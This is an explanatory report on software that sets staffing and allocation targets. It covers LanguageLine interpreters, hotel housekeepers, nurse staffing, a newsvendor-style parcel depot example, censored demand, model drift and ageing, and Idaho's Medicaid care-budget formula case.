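# AI systems that set staffing and allocation targets: stale data, error detection and explanations to staff

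## How software comes to set a staffing or allocation target

Employers and public bodies use software to work out how many people a shift needs, how much work each person should do and who receives what share of a budget. This is usually called algorithmic management. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines it as the use of programmed procedures, with or without artificial intelligence, to coordinate labour in an organisation. Staff receive an operational target, which is a number or an assignment they must work to, such as nurses per shift, parcels per hour or a care budget per client. HCA, an American hospital chain, has such a tool for scheduling nurses, and in Australia an algorithm sorts older people into funding levels for home care.

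About one worker in five in the European Union gets tasks from such a system. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 21%, based on telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 member states in late 2024 and early 2025. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) gives a figure of 18% of employees, using a separate 2024 survey by the EU's agency for working conditions.

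The two surveys disagree on working hours, with 24% in the first and 10% in the second. The wording of the questions may explain the gap. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues asked whether a digital device automatically allocates people's shifts to them. Someone whose manager writes the rota and sends it out through an app might well say yes, even after a preamble about systems that run with little or no human input. A stricter threshold is probably not the reason, since Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts any program that does the job to a large extent or to some extent.

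Surveys of employers give much higher numbers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries and found that 90% of firms in the United States had at least one such tool, compared with 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. A firm counted if it used a tool for any of 15 purposes, which include setting targets for workers but also simply monitoring working time. The percentages therefore don't show how many people work to targets set by software.

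### From records to a published number

LanguageLine Solutions, a California company, supplies interpreters by phone and video to hospitals, courts and public agencies. In 2025 it switched to NiCE, a workforce management program. The company says the program forecasts call volume, determines schedules and monitors events such as bad weather and travel disruption, according to KERA News' *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay*, an NPR report from May 2026. A program of this kind uses past calls to work out how many people are needed.

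The software starts from records of how many calls came in, at what hour, in which language and how long they lasted. The phone system logs these automatically, but an analyst or the software vendor chooses how far back the data goes. The software can pick up a Christmas dip only if the data covers more than one Christmas, so some of the data will deliberately be over a year old.

The program uses the records to forecast demand. The vendor usually supplies the forecasting method, and the employer's planning team decides how often to refit the model. A forecast made this morning may come from a model that nobody has refitted since installation. Suppose the program forecasts 240 calls between nine and ten next Tuesday.

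To convert calls into staff numbers, the program needs a labour standard, the assumed time or effort for one unit of work. If a call takes ten minutes, 240 calls in an hour make 2,400 minutes of work, enough to occupy 40 interpreters for the full hour. The ten minutes may come from a time study, the vendor's default settings or a negotiation with a union. The system can run without anyone measuring it again, so it can easily be the oldest number in the calculation. Labour standards are easy to see in hotel work. Luz Nuñez, a housekeeper at a resort near Palm Springs whom Proof News interviewed for *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*, must earn 420 "credits" a day in an app. Each credit is worth roughly one minute of cleaning, so the quota assumes about seven hours of work. If the rooms take eight hours, the quota stays at 420 and she has to find time for the extra hour of cleaning.

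Then come the cost weights and the limits. A weight states how bad one outcome is compared with another, for instance a paid minute without a call against a caller who waits. Managers choose the weights, sometimes only by leaving the vendor's defaults alone. Limits come from law, from contracts and from company rules; the mandatory 15 seconds between calls at LanguageLine is one. Both kinds of number tend to date from the last budget round or the last contract. In the imaginary case, the manager wants interpreters on calls for no more than 80% of their paid time, and the sum becomes

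staff = calls per hour × minutes per call ÷ (60 × share of paid time on calls)

or 240 × 10 ÷ (60 × 0.8) = 50 interpreters. Real call centres add an allowance for the fact that calls arrive in bunches, but the structure is the same.

An optimiser, a program written by the vendor, now searches possible rosters for the cheapest one within the limits. This determines which 50 people work and when they take their breaks. The optimiser runs afresh each time, so its own age is rarely a problem. But each result carries the date of the run, even though it may depend on a labour standard from years ago.

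Finally, a person publishes the roster, or the system does so automatically. This can happen weeks ahead or with almost no notice. Yves Valerus, who interprets between Haitian Creole and English for LanguageLine, told NPR that she could have a regular schedule on a Thursday and find by the end of her shift that Friday had become unpaid time off. On some days she came back from lunch to find no more work. Daniel Schneider, who leads a Harvard project on hourly work, told NPR that this shifts business risk from companies to workers. Late cancellation also affects the cost weights, because an employer that can cancel an hour without paying for it loses little when the forecast is too high and so has less reason to improve the forecast.

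A single published target can reflect choices by a vendor, an analyst, a finance department and a union negotiator, and some of the people who made them may have left years ago. Among managers in the OECD survey who use such tools, 27% reported that they could not follow the logic of a decision or recommendation, and 28% that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong one.

### Other designs

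The arrangement just described, a forecast followed by an optimiser, fits LanguageLine's account of NiCE. Two other designs put the assumptions in different places.

A fixed formula is simpler. Somebody chooses the inputs and weights once, and the program then multiplies and adds. The US state of Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for disabled adults, and a rule requiring one nurse for a set number of beds is another example. Anyone who has the weights can redo the calculation by hand. But new records do not change the weights, so the formula stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

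A learned policy maps the present situation directly to an assignment. Developers train a model on past or simulated assignments, rewarding those that score well, and the model then proposes who should do what. A general language model can do the same job if an operator gives it the staff list, the rules and the day's requests as text and asks for a roster. In either case there may be no separate forecast or labour standard to look up. What the model has learned about call length is spread across its parameters, and with a language model it also depends partly on the documents supplied. A reviewer therefore cannot look up the assumed ten minutes per call and compare it with last month's calls, but has to run test cases and examine what the model proposes.

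### Advice, default or binding result

Staffing and allocation software varies in how much control it leaves to people. It may advise a manager, who consults its number while making the roster. It may set a default that takes effect unless a manager changes it (an override). Or it may set a binding target that nobody on site can change.

These degrees depend on a person's role, since a roster that a manager can change is still binding on the interpreter who receives it. They also depend on time and staffing, because a default that no manager has time to look at is binding in practice. At LanguageLine, neither the company's statement to NPR nor the interpreters' accounts show whether a supervisor reviewed the cancelled hours before the interpreters saw them.

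Employers can change how much of a decision they leave to a system without replacing it. In several American cities, software assigns hotel housekeepers rooms in a set order. In Las Vegas, their union reached agreements with the major employers on the Strip in late 2022, the radio programme Marketplace reported. The software still assigns the rooms and now mostly keeps each housekeeper near her station, but she chooses the order and may clean a vacant room that is not on her list.

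### Old data, or the wrong goal

Stale data was accurate when somebody recorded it but no longer describes the work that the target governs. Suppose that calls on the imaginary line now last twelve minutes, because more of them come from hospitals, but the labour standard is still ten minutes. The program still sets the target at 50 interpreters. Each interpreter still takes 4.8 calls an hour, but the average pause between calls falls from two and a half minutes to thirty seconds.

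Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in demand, or in the relation between them, relative to the data the developers used to build the system. Examples include longer calls and a fall in the number of callers. Miscalibration is a systematic gap between what the system predicts and what happens. If a planner staffs for a level that demand is forecast to exceed on one day in five, and demand exceeds it on one day in two, the forecast is miscalibrated. Drift often causes miscalibration, but a model can also be miscalibrated from its first day because somebody fitted it badly.

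The objective can also be wrong even when the data is right, because the goal is not one that staff or clients would accept. If calls again take ten minutes and every record is correct, but the manager raises the target share of paid time on calls from 80% to about 95%, the program sets the staffing target at 42 interpreters and the average pause is again thirty seconds. An interpreter on the line cannot tell this case from the one with the outdated standard. Timing the calls again would correct the outdated standard, but it would not resolve a dispute about what the employer should aim for.

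The problem with the hotel software seems to be mainly a wrong objective. Housekeepers who had to follow its cleaning order got rooms with heavy lifting back to back and had to move their equipment from floor to floor, according to KERA News. A more current list of vacant rooms would not have changed that. Jodi Forlizzi, who studied hotel work in a project with the American trade unions, told US senators that housekeepers who can choose their own order pick the one that meets the quota with the least wear on their bodies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Forlizzi Briefs Senators on AI in the Workforce*. The software can order rooms around other concerns, and Forlizzi gives preparing for conference guests as an example. It accounts for physical strain only if someone includes strain in the objective.

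*Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that most systems include the employer's concerns, such as coverage rules, predicted demand and cost ceilings, and that there is no technical obstacle to adding minimum rest or a preferred band of weekly hours. CEPS concludes that regulators should target harmful design choices rather than optimisation itself. Carlos Aramayo, who leads a hotel workers' union in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, is much more hostile to the software, yet he told a US Senate committee in 2025 that its effects were "management decisions". Most of the testimony about hotels comes from unions or from research in partnership with them, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

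LanguageLine is harder to classify. Interpreters told NPR that they used to have a minute or two between calls and now have only the mandatory 15 seconds. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports much the same about busy hours, based on accounts from a half dozen employees. The Communications Workers of America (2026), the union trying to organise them, surveyed 245 interpreters at LanguageLine and a sister company, and 76% strongly disagreed that they get enough time to recover between calls. NPR also reviewed tax forms showing that several workers' pay fell by between 5% and 34% from 2024 to 2025, though one part-time worker's gross pay did not fall.

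The company replied that it "absolutely and categorically" does not want such conditions for its interpreters and that a health and safety committee reviews workplace matters. It attributed the schedule changes to "lower-than-expected volumes" and industry-wide difficulties, including new federal policies. It also acknowledged that schedules had been less predictable than normal and said it was calibrating the system to make them more stable. NiCE did not respond to NPR's request for an interview.

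Lower call volumes are a form of drift and would explain fewer paid hours. They do not by themselves explain shorter pauses, because fewer calls for the same number of interpreters would make the pauses longer. If the interpreters' accounts hold generally, rostered hours fell faster than the work did. An outdated figure for call length could cause that, and so could a decision to keep people busier. Since the new software and the downturn arrived in the same year, their effects cannot be separated using pay slips and interviews. Identifying the cause would require the company's labour standard, its goal for time on calls and its recent call lengths.

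## How old data produces a wrong target without an alarm

A staffing program checks its plan against its own forecast, labour standard and costs. If these inputs are out of date, the plan can pass every check and still leave shifts short. An invented example shows roughly how large the error can get and why it tends to persist.

### An invented parcel depot

The manager of a parcel depot sets the number of workers for each shift a day ahead. The number needed follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, so about two shifts in three need between 18 and 22 workers. One worker too many costs the depot 150 in idle wages, while one too few costs 600 in overtime and late parcels.

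Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one. The solution comes from asking whether one more worker is worth the money. Let F(n) be the probability that demand is no higher than n. If the depot already has n workers, another one saves 600 when demand exceeds n, which has probability 1 − F(n), and wastes 150 when it does not. Adding workers pays as long as

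600 × (1 − F(n)) > 150 × F(n)

and stops paying once F(n) reaches 600 ÷ (600 + 150), or 80%. The depot should therefore have enough workers to meet demand on 80% of shifts. In a normal distribution that level lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the target is 20 + 0.84 × 2 = 21.7, which the manager rounds to 22. The rule works for any pair of costs: the cost of a shortage, divided by the sum of the two costs, gives the share of shifts to cover. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, call this share the critical fractile.

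Demand then rises by 10%, to a mean of 22 with the same spread, and nobody updates the forecast.

| Situation | Mean demand | Target | Shifts short of staff | Expected cost per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 20 | 22 | 16% | 425 |
| After the rise, old target | 22 | 22 | 50% | 598 |
| After the rise, corrected target | 22 | 24 | 16% | 425 |
| Software's own report after the rise | 20 | 22 | 16% | 425 |

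The software reports an optimal plan throughout, and the plan is optimal for a mean of 20. The target included about two more workers than the average shift needed, to absorb ordinary variation. The 10% rise in demand uses up that margin, so the share of short shifts triples and the cost rises by 41%. An optimiser doesn't detect the change because it never compares the forecast with what happened, so a separate statistical alarm is needed to do that.

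A fall in demand of the same size would cost slightly more, about 613 per shift, almost all of it in idle time. But idle workers are easy to see, and the drop in work will show up more clearly in the records than a shortage would.

### Why retraining can return the same target

Refitting the forecast to recent shifts fixes the problem if the depot counts every parcel that arrives, including those still on the floor at the end of the shift. The refitted mean is then 22, and the rule gives 23.7, or 24 workers.

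Many workplaces record only completed work. Twenty-two people working at the standard pace cannot complete 25 people's work, so every shift that needed more than 22 is recorded as 22. Demand that goes unrecorded because there were too few staff to meet it is called censored demand, and it affects half of all shifts at the depot. The recorded mean is about 21.2 instead of 22, and the recorded standard deviation is about 1.2 instead of 2, because the cap removes all the variation in the upper half. The newsvendor rule now gives 21.2 + 0.84 × 1.2 = 22.2, and the manager again rounds to 22. Some programs read the 80% level straight from the records instead of using the normal curve, and they return exactly 22 because half the entries are 22.

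Even a manual correction may not last. If the manager raises the target from 22 to 24 for a few months, the records can reach 24 but still miss the busiest shifts. A program that fits a normal curve to them finds a mean of 21.8, a standard deviation of 1.7 and a target of 23.3, so it sets 23 and undoes half of the correction. If demand instead falls to a mean of 18, the cap of 22 hardly matters, and the next refit lowers the target to 20. A system that learns from completed work therefore adjusts downwards more readily than upwards.

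Most of the theory on this comes from retail, where sales can never exceed stock. According to Kumar and Mouchtaki, retail forecasters commonly treat sales as demand. The standard correction is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from survival analysis that uses a record of which observations hit the limit to move their weight to higher values. At the depot, it would recover the distribution only up to 22 workers.

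Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, proved that no method can guarantee finding the right quantity to stock unless at least that much has been stocked before. Otherwise, some excess cost remains in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The depot doesn't meet this condition because the right level is 23.7 workers and it has never had more than 22.

Hssaine and Sinclair's algorithm first estimates how often demand stayed within the highest past level and compares this share with the critical fractile, a check that a manager could copy. At the depot the share is 50% and it should be 80%, so the records show that 22 is too low, but not by how much. A planner could assume that demand is still normal, infer the missing upper half from the lower half and arrive at 24. That assumption is true in this invented case, but a real depot would have no data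 from the upper half to support it.

Waiting for more records of the same kind hardly helps. In the calculations of Kumar and Mouchtaki, the Kaplan-Meier method stops improving after a few tens of observations if they all come from the same low stock level. Given 50 such observations, replacing one with a period that had enough stock to meet any demand cut the worst-case excess cost by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%. These figures are worst-case guarantees and assume that demand does not change while the data comes in. The equivalent at the depot would be to put 28 workers on a handful of shifts and count what they complete.

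Demand that changes is harder to handle when it is also censored. With complete records, a program can compare recent demand with older demand and start afresh when the two differ. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) explains that censored records leave out the upper part of the distribution, so the program cannot make that comparison directly. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (Van der Haar, Willems and Arts, 2026) offers a method that learns order quantities from censored data and other information about each period, and it performed better on real retail data. The method requires past stock levels, so an employer that wants to use anything similar has to store the number of people on each shift with the work they completed. This is impossible if the system overwrites old rosters.

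### When people adapt to the target

Staff often exceed the cap on completed work, which assumes that 22 people do the work of 22. Suppose the depot's labour standard is 100 parcels per worker per shift and 2,400 parcels arrive, which is work for 24 people. The 22 on the roster can clear them if each handles about 109, by hurrying or skipping a break. The records then correctly show that 22 people cleared 2,400 parcels with none left over, but they don't show the effort it took.

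If a planner then updates the labour standard from these records, 109 parcels per worker becomes the normal pace. On a day with 2,600 parcels, the program will roster 24 people instead of the 26 it would have rostered under the old standard. Those 24 may hurry again, and the next update may raise the standard further. Parcels per worker measures what people did under the target, which can be more than they can keep up for a year. Injuries, sick leave and resignations may follow, but they are usually recorded in a different database from the one used for the forecast.

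Customers also adapt, as airlines found when they used past sales to decide how many seats to hold back for passengers paying the higher fare. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) describes what happens if some passengers would pay the high fare but buy a cheap ticket when they can get one. The more cheap seats the airline offers, the fewer high-fare tickets it sells. The airline then concludes that few people want high-fare tickets, holds back fewer seats for the next flight and sells even fewer of them.

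In one example, a plane has 100 seats and the cheap fare is 70% of the full one. The best number of seats to hold back is 95, but the airline's mistaken model gives 70, which already loses some revenue. In simulation, when the airline re-estimates demand after every flight, the number falls to the worst possible value, a worse result than if the airline had left the model alone. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) later published the full analysis.

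This loop can occur even if the airline counts every customer it turns away, because the airline's decision changes what customers ask for. A similar loop could develop at a clinic that has few receptionists on Mondays. Patients who can't get through learn to call on Tuesdays, the clinic records fewer Monday calls, and the program schedules even fewer receptionists for Mondays. Counting abandoned calls would not fully solve this, because some patients no longer call on Mondays at all.

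### What can drift

At the depot, the amount of work changed. Other changes can make a target wrong even when the amount of work stays the same, and they need different fixes.

The inputs to the forecast may change, which statisticians call covariate shift. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, give the example of American hospitals moving from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10. From the day of the switch, a program that predicts nursing hours from diagnosis codes would receive codes that were not in its training data, even though the patients would be no sicker or healthier than the day before.

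The relation between inputs and demand may also change (concept drift). A home care agency might forecast visits from the number of clients over 80. If the local hospital starts discharging people earlier, the same number of clients will need more visits, but no input to the forecast will look unusual. Xiong and colleagues point out that the two kinds of drift often arrive together, because a change in practice can alter both what staff record and what the records mean.

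Refitting the forecast does not correct an outdated labour standard. If the depot still receives 2,000 parcels a shift, but they are bulkier and each takes 10% longer to handle, the work needs 22 people instead of 20. Comparing forecast and actual parcel numbers won't reveal that the target is two people short, because the parcel forecast is still accurate.

Drift can also affect one part of an operation and leave the total unchanged. If the depot's night shift gets busier while the day shift gets quieter, a check on weekly totals will miss both changes. This may be the most common pattern. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) tested 1,010 prediction tasks on American insurance data from 2015 to 2020. It found a shift across the whole population in 9.7% of tasks, and a shift in at least one subgroup in 93.0%.

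A language model's information can also be out of date because its training data ends at a fixed date. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) notes that models, including large ones such as GPT-4 and Gemini, lose accuracy on data from after their training period, and that frequent retraining is too expensive. If a new agreement at a hospital has lengthened the minimum rest between shifts, and an operator asks a model for a roster without supplying that agreement, the model may apply the rule that was common in its training data.

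A model that keeps notes from one session to the next can also become less reliable over time, even if nobody changes it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found this decline in tests over long simulated periods, while the systems' replies remained well formed. The decline was sharp for information that the system has to derive from earlier entries. In rostering, a running total of the hours each nurse has worked this month would be one example.

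### Nurse staffing from patient charts

Hospital data that is only a few hours out of date can distort the next staffing target. National Nurses United (2024), an American nurses' union, describes this problem in electronic health records from Epic and Oracle, the two dominant vendors. Every four to five hours the software analyses what nurses have charted, estimates how much care the patients need and predicts staffing for the next shift. But nurses often chart late, because they attend to patients first. The union reports that the systems underestimate how much care patients need, and that staffing is too low as a result.

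Suppose the nurses on a ward have given 60 hours of care since the last reading but have charted only 48 of them. The estimate of need is then a fifth too low. Nurses probably fall furthest behind on charting when the ward is busiest, so the error would be largest on the days when it does the most harm. The next shift would then be short-staffed and fall even further behind.

Some care never enters the record. Nurses at the hospital group Kaiser Permanente told the union that Epic does not properly count treatments such as continuous bladder irrigation, which require repeated visits to the patient's room. Craig Cedotal, who treats children with cancer at a Kaiser hospital in Oakland, described hours of preparing and double-checking chemotherapy before the child arrives. He called the software's result "more a snapshot of what we've done" than a reflection of what the nurses need. A hospital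 could correct for late entries by waiting a few hours before running the calculation, but it would still miss work that has no field in the chart.

The union also surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. According to Advisory Board, a health care research firm, half said their employer used an algorithm to rate how ill patients are and how much nursing they need, and 69% of those said their own assessments differed from the computer's. The disagreement does not show who was right, and nurses who belong to a union campaigning on the issue may be more critical than others. The union's magazine adds that 29% could not override the software. According to Advisory Board, that figure refers to devices that capture images and sounds from patients, for example to score pain, so it is not evidence about staffing targets.

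Epic, Oracle and Kaiser Permanente do not appear to have answered these claims in public. There is a reasonable case for the software. It applies one measure to every ward and updates it several times a day, whereas a fixed nurse-to-bed ratio doesn't reflect how ill the patients are. Nurses who judge their own staffing also have an interest in the answer. These are reasons to have a common measure, but the software still works from incomplete charts when charting is late. A hospital could settle much of the dispute by timing the care on a sample of shifts and comparing it with the hours the software inferred.

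### How models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how forecasts decay. They used 32 datasets: patients' waits at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 American airports, 11 share prices, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They trained four common types of model on one year of data from each dataset, then tested them on later data. They repeated this thousands of times with randomly chosen starting dates, so that no single event could explain the result.

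The researchers excluded data with abrupt changes and kept only models that predicted well at the start. Even so, 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data got worse with age, some slowly and others suddenly. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simpler model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the range of errors widened. A staffing target is especially sensitive to this because the newsvendor rule adds a margin based on the spread of demand. If the real spread at the depot grew from 2 to 4 while the mean stayed at 20, the correct target would rise from 22 to 23, but a check of average demand would not detect the change.

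A weather model trained on only three months of data made larger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year. But a longer history includes older data, and whoever corrects the target has to decide how much of it to keep.

Vela and colleagues concluded that ageing is separate from drift and that its causes lie in the models. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that ageing happens. They excluded abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but the relation between inputs and outcome could still have changed slowly, which is also drift. Their comparison of models does support the narrower claim that two models can respond very differently to the same data, so measuring drift alone is a poor way to tell which targets have gone wrong.

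Later work has moved from counting failures to building models that last longer. Xiong and colleagues combined models from earlier periods with a small amount of current data and optimised for the worst plausible mixture of the two. They tested the method on predictions of suicide risk from hospital records covering 2005 to 2021, and it stayed more stable than the alternatives when diagnosis codes changed and during the pandemic. The method assumes that future conditions will roughly resemble a mixture of past and present ones, so it would give little protection to a depot that has only handled parcels and takes on a furniture retailer.

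### Two studies of learned staffing policies

Much of this evidence concerns stock, hospital predictions and air travel. Two studies from 2026 examine staffing itself, using policies that turn data directly into an assignment.

In *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026) simulated a workplace with 40 employees and 20 shifts. A policy decided who worked when, using a forecast of the staff each shift would need, stated as a percentage of the most it could ever need. They trained the policy on forecasts that averaged 40%, then tested it on new cases with the same average and on cases that averaged 77.5%. Each unfilled place on a shift cost 500, compared with wages of 8 to 15.

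Researchers compared three ways of training a scheduling policy. The first imitates schedules that would have been optimal in hindsight. The second minimises cost directly and must cover every shift in the training data. The third adds a safety margin in case demand differs from the training data.

| Training method | Average cost, demand at 40% | Average cost, demand at 77.5% | Places unfilled at 77.5% |
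|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating optimal schedules | 3,089 | 28,457 | 55 |
| Minimising cost and covering shifts | 1,017 | 14,018 | 26 |
| The same with a safety margin | 1,310 | 6,686 | 11 |

At 77.5% demand, the 20 shifts needed about 133 places filled in total, so the imitating policy left roughly two in five empty. A planner with perfect foresight would have paid 1,685. The policy received forecasts at least as accurate as those in training, but it failed because its rule for turning a forecast into a roster had only ever fitted low demand. A conventional optimiser with the same forecasts would either find a roster that covers the shifts or report that none exists, but a learned policy of this kind always returns a roster and gives no warning.

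The researchers write, "More training data does not reveal the shift". The imitating policy cost about 28,000 whether it trained on 50 old cases or 500. The policy that minimised cost improved with more data, from 16,913 to 9,641, but was still far from adequate.

The safety margin helped most, but it cost 29% more than the cheapest policy when demand stayed normal. The result probably overstates how well the method would work in practice, because Pourahmadi and colleagues scaled the candidate margins to the measured distance between the training data and the high-demand test, which an employer would not know in advance. The study also used only simulated demand, and its near-doubling of average demand is a much harsher test than the depot's 10%.

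The other study, *Learning to Staff*, uses real records. Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues at Amazon (2026) trained policies that move workers between stations in a warehouse sorting system. Their training data covered 31,366 logged shifts, nearly 42,000 hours of operation at several sites. One method was offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from logged decisions and their results without experimenting on a live warehouse. In simulation, it raised throughput by 2.4% compared with managers' actual decisions. A simpler method, imitating past decisions with extra training on the best shifts, raised it by 2.1%.

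The researchers also gave language models a written summary of each line's staffing, output and queues. With instructions alone, a mid-sized open model did between 2.0% and 3.5% worse than the managers. Adding examples to the prompt made the results worse, because the model copied the moves in them instead of working from the current state of the warehouse. After training on past decisions and on comparisons from a simulator, a smaller model matched the managers and then exceeded them by 0.6%. These were Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do with a prompt.

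All of these gains were measured only in simulators, and the researchers are cautious about them. They replayed the managers' decisions exactly as logged, even when the simulated warehouse had diverged from the real one, while the learned policies could respond to what was happening in the simulation. The two simulators the study reports on also had errors of 9.5% and 15.8% in total throughput, several times the size of the improvement.

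Kujanpää and colleagues want managers to be able to change or reject the suggestions, and they propose that a deployed system could keep learning from managers' decisions. This could add knowledge that no sensor records. It could also create another feedback loop. If managers accept most suggestions for lack of time, the new training data will consist largely of the system's own choices.

The researchers assume that the warehouse's operations stay the same, so the study does not test stale data. If Amazon changed the conveyors or the mix of goods, the simulator and the policy would both be out of date, but rerunning the evaluation on the old simulator would still show a 2.4% improvement.

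## Checking the records before a target is put to use

An employer or public body can find many of these faults before anyone works to the target. Most of the checks need only counting and a list of dates. Somebody has to check the records themselves, because a model built on bad records can still score well when tested against those records. A lawsuit over Idaho's formula for care budgets produced detailed evidence of what can happen when nobody checks them.

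### A care budget formula in Idaho

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the U.S. public health insurance program for people who are poor or disabled. Each year an assessor visits the client and fills in a form of about six pages on needs such as feeding, mobility and toileting. A spreadsheet program then converts the answers into a budget, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in K.W. v. Armstrong. The program starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For a client called K.C., it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94, and then adjusted that figure for her other answers. The cost of her services had to stay within the final total.

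The calculation in Idaho was simple enough for a clerk to check with a pocket calculator, but clients could not check it because the state kept the amounts secret. Stanley (2017) interviewed Richard Eppink, the clients' lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, for *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*. Eppink said people had contacted him because their budgets had suddenly dropped by 20% or 30%, and that the state called the formula a trade secret when he asked for the reason. The state later offered to show the figures to the 12 residents who were then suing if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but they refused, the Associated Press (2016) reported. The court ordered the state to disclose the formula and blocked the cuts. That restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement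 Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

The clients' lawyers then paid experts about $50,000, by Eppink's account, to examine the formula and its data. When he questioned officials under oath about how the answers became a dollar figure, each one pointed to somebody else. Eppink represents one side, but much of the evidence the court relied on came from the state's own analyst and program manager.

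### Dates, and what has changed since

A reviewer can begin by writing down the first and last date of every data source, since the call records may run to last month while the absence records stop a year earlier. The reviewer can then list what has changed since those dates, such as new sites, contracts, rules and software. This helps find changes that somebody in the organisation knew about but never connected with the target, though not changes that nobody noticed, such as a slow increase in the time each job takes.

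Idaho built its formula from records from 2009 and 2010, which were five to seven years old when the court ruled in March 2016. At least one important rule had changed in the meantime. Under a 2011 state law, managers reviewing a client's complaint could raise the budget only if the client's health and safety required it.

The department knew it needed to recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. It had changed earlier versions more often, and the court's *Preliminary Injunction* lists three from May to July 2009, two of them four days apart. The court did not establish whether needs or costs had changed after 2010, so the Idaho case is stronger evidence of poor records and missing checks than of stale data.

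### Records lost in cleaning

Before fitting a model, analysts remove records that are incomplete or obviously wrong. A reviewer should ask how many records remain after each step and why the others were removed. The court gave Idaho's figures as follows.

| Step | Records left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 | 100% |
| After discarding plainly wrong records | about 2,212 | 63% |
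| After removing 643 with unmatched Medicaid numbers | about 1,569 | 45% |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 | 28% |
| Used by the software | 733 | 21% |

Between the third and fourth rows, the department dealt with incomplete or implausible records, including one that gave a client a budget of $24 million and others with incomplete totals of paid claims. The software then rejected another 265 records. The department did not find out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that they lacked essential data from the needs assessment.

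The court wrote that 66% of the original sample went unused, but that percentage fits the roughly 2,212 records left after the first discard, of which the software used a third. Measured from the original 3,512 records, the loss is 79%. Eppink's statement that the state threw out two-thirds of its records appears to start from the same 2,212 records. A report that gives only one percentage for data loss should therefore state what it is a percentage of.

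The state replied that the loss did not matter because 733 records were still a statistically significant sample. A random sample of that size can estimate the share of clients with a particular need to within about four percentage points, 19 times out of 20. But these 733 were the records left after the cleaning, not a random selection. If clients with complicated care were more likely to have incomplete claims, the sample would underrepresent them, and a larger sample with the same gaps would have the same bias.

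The court objected instead that, even if the sample was large enough, so many known errors pointed to many unknown ones and to a lack of quality control. Cleaning catches an implausible figure, such as a budget of $24 million, but not a plausible error, such as $24,000 entered in place of $42,000. Counting the lost records misses plausible errors too. To find them, a reviewer has to draw some of the surviving records at random and check each against the original paperwork.

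The reviewer should also compare the discarded records with the ones that were kept, using whatever fields both still have, such as site, age or month. If one hospital supplied 10% of the records before cleaning and 1% afterwards, the model has learned almost nothing about that hospital.

### Changed definitions and missing groups

A field can keep its name while its meaning changes. A warehouse may start counting returns as parcels, or a clinic may start counting phone consultations as visits. Plotting each field by month shows such a change as a sudden jump, which the people who enter the data can usually explain. The plot won't show a gradual change in judgement, such as assessors becoming stricter about who needs "assistance" with dressing and who needs only "supervision". Asking two assessors to score the same clients independently would show whether they agree today, and rescoring a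 few old cases would show whether the standard has changed.

Derrick Snow, the department's principal research analyst, found that Idaho's Region 3, which includes Caldwell, had fewer records in the data than its size warranted. He called the difference "substantial" and attributed it to a database transition that left the region's records incomplete. Comparing each region's share of clients with its share of usable records would have shown the gap before launch.

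A group that is missing from the training data is usually missing from the test data too. Suppose one client in five lives in a certain region, but only one surviving record in twenty comes from there. If the formula sets budgets $5,000 too low in that region and correctly everywhere else, the average shortfall is $1,000 across all clients but $250 across the surviving records, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

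The comparison needs to cover not only sites but also groups that matter for the work, such as night shifts, new clients or callers who speak a particular language. It can't reveal people who never enter the records, such as patients who gave up on phoning the clinic. It can also miss poor records if a group has its full share of them but they are worse than everyone else's.

### The age of the labour standards

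Every labour standard should have a date, a source and a note of where it was measured. An old date is a good reason to time the work again on a sample of shifts, though it does not prove that the standard is wrong. Timing the work again catches the call that now takes twelve minutes instead of ten, but misses tasks that have no unit, such as preparing chemotherapy. The observer should time shifts with enough people on them and check that everyone takes their breaks, so that a hurried pace does not become the standard, as it did at the depot.

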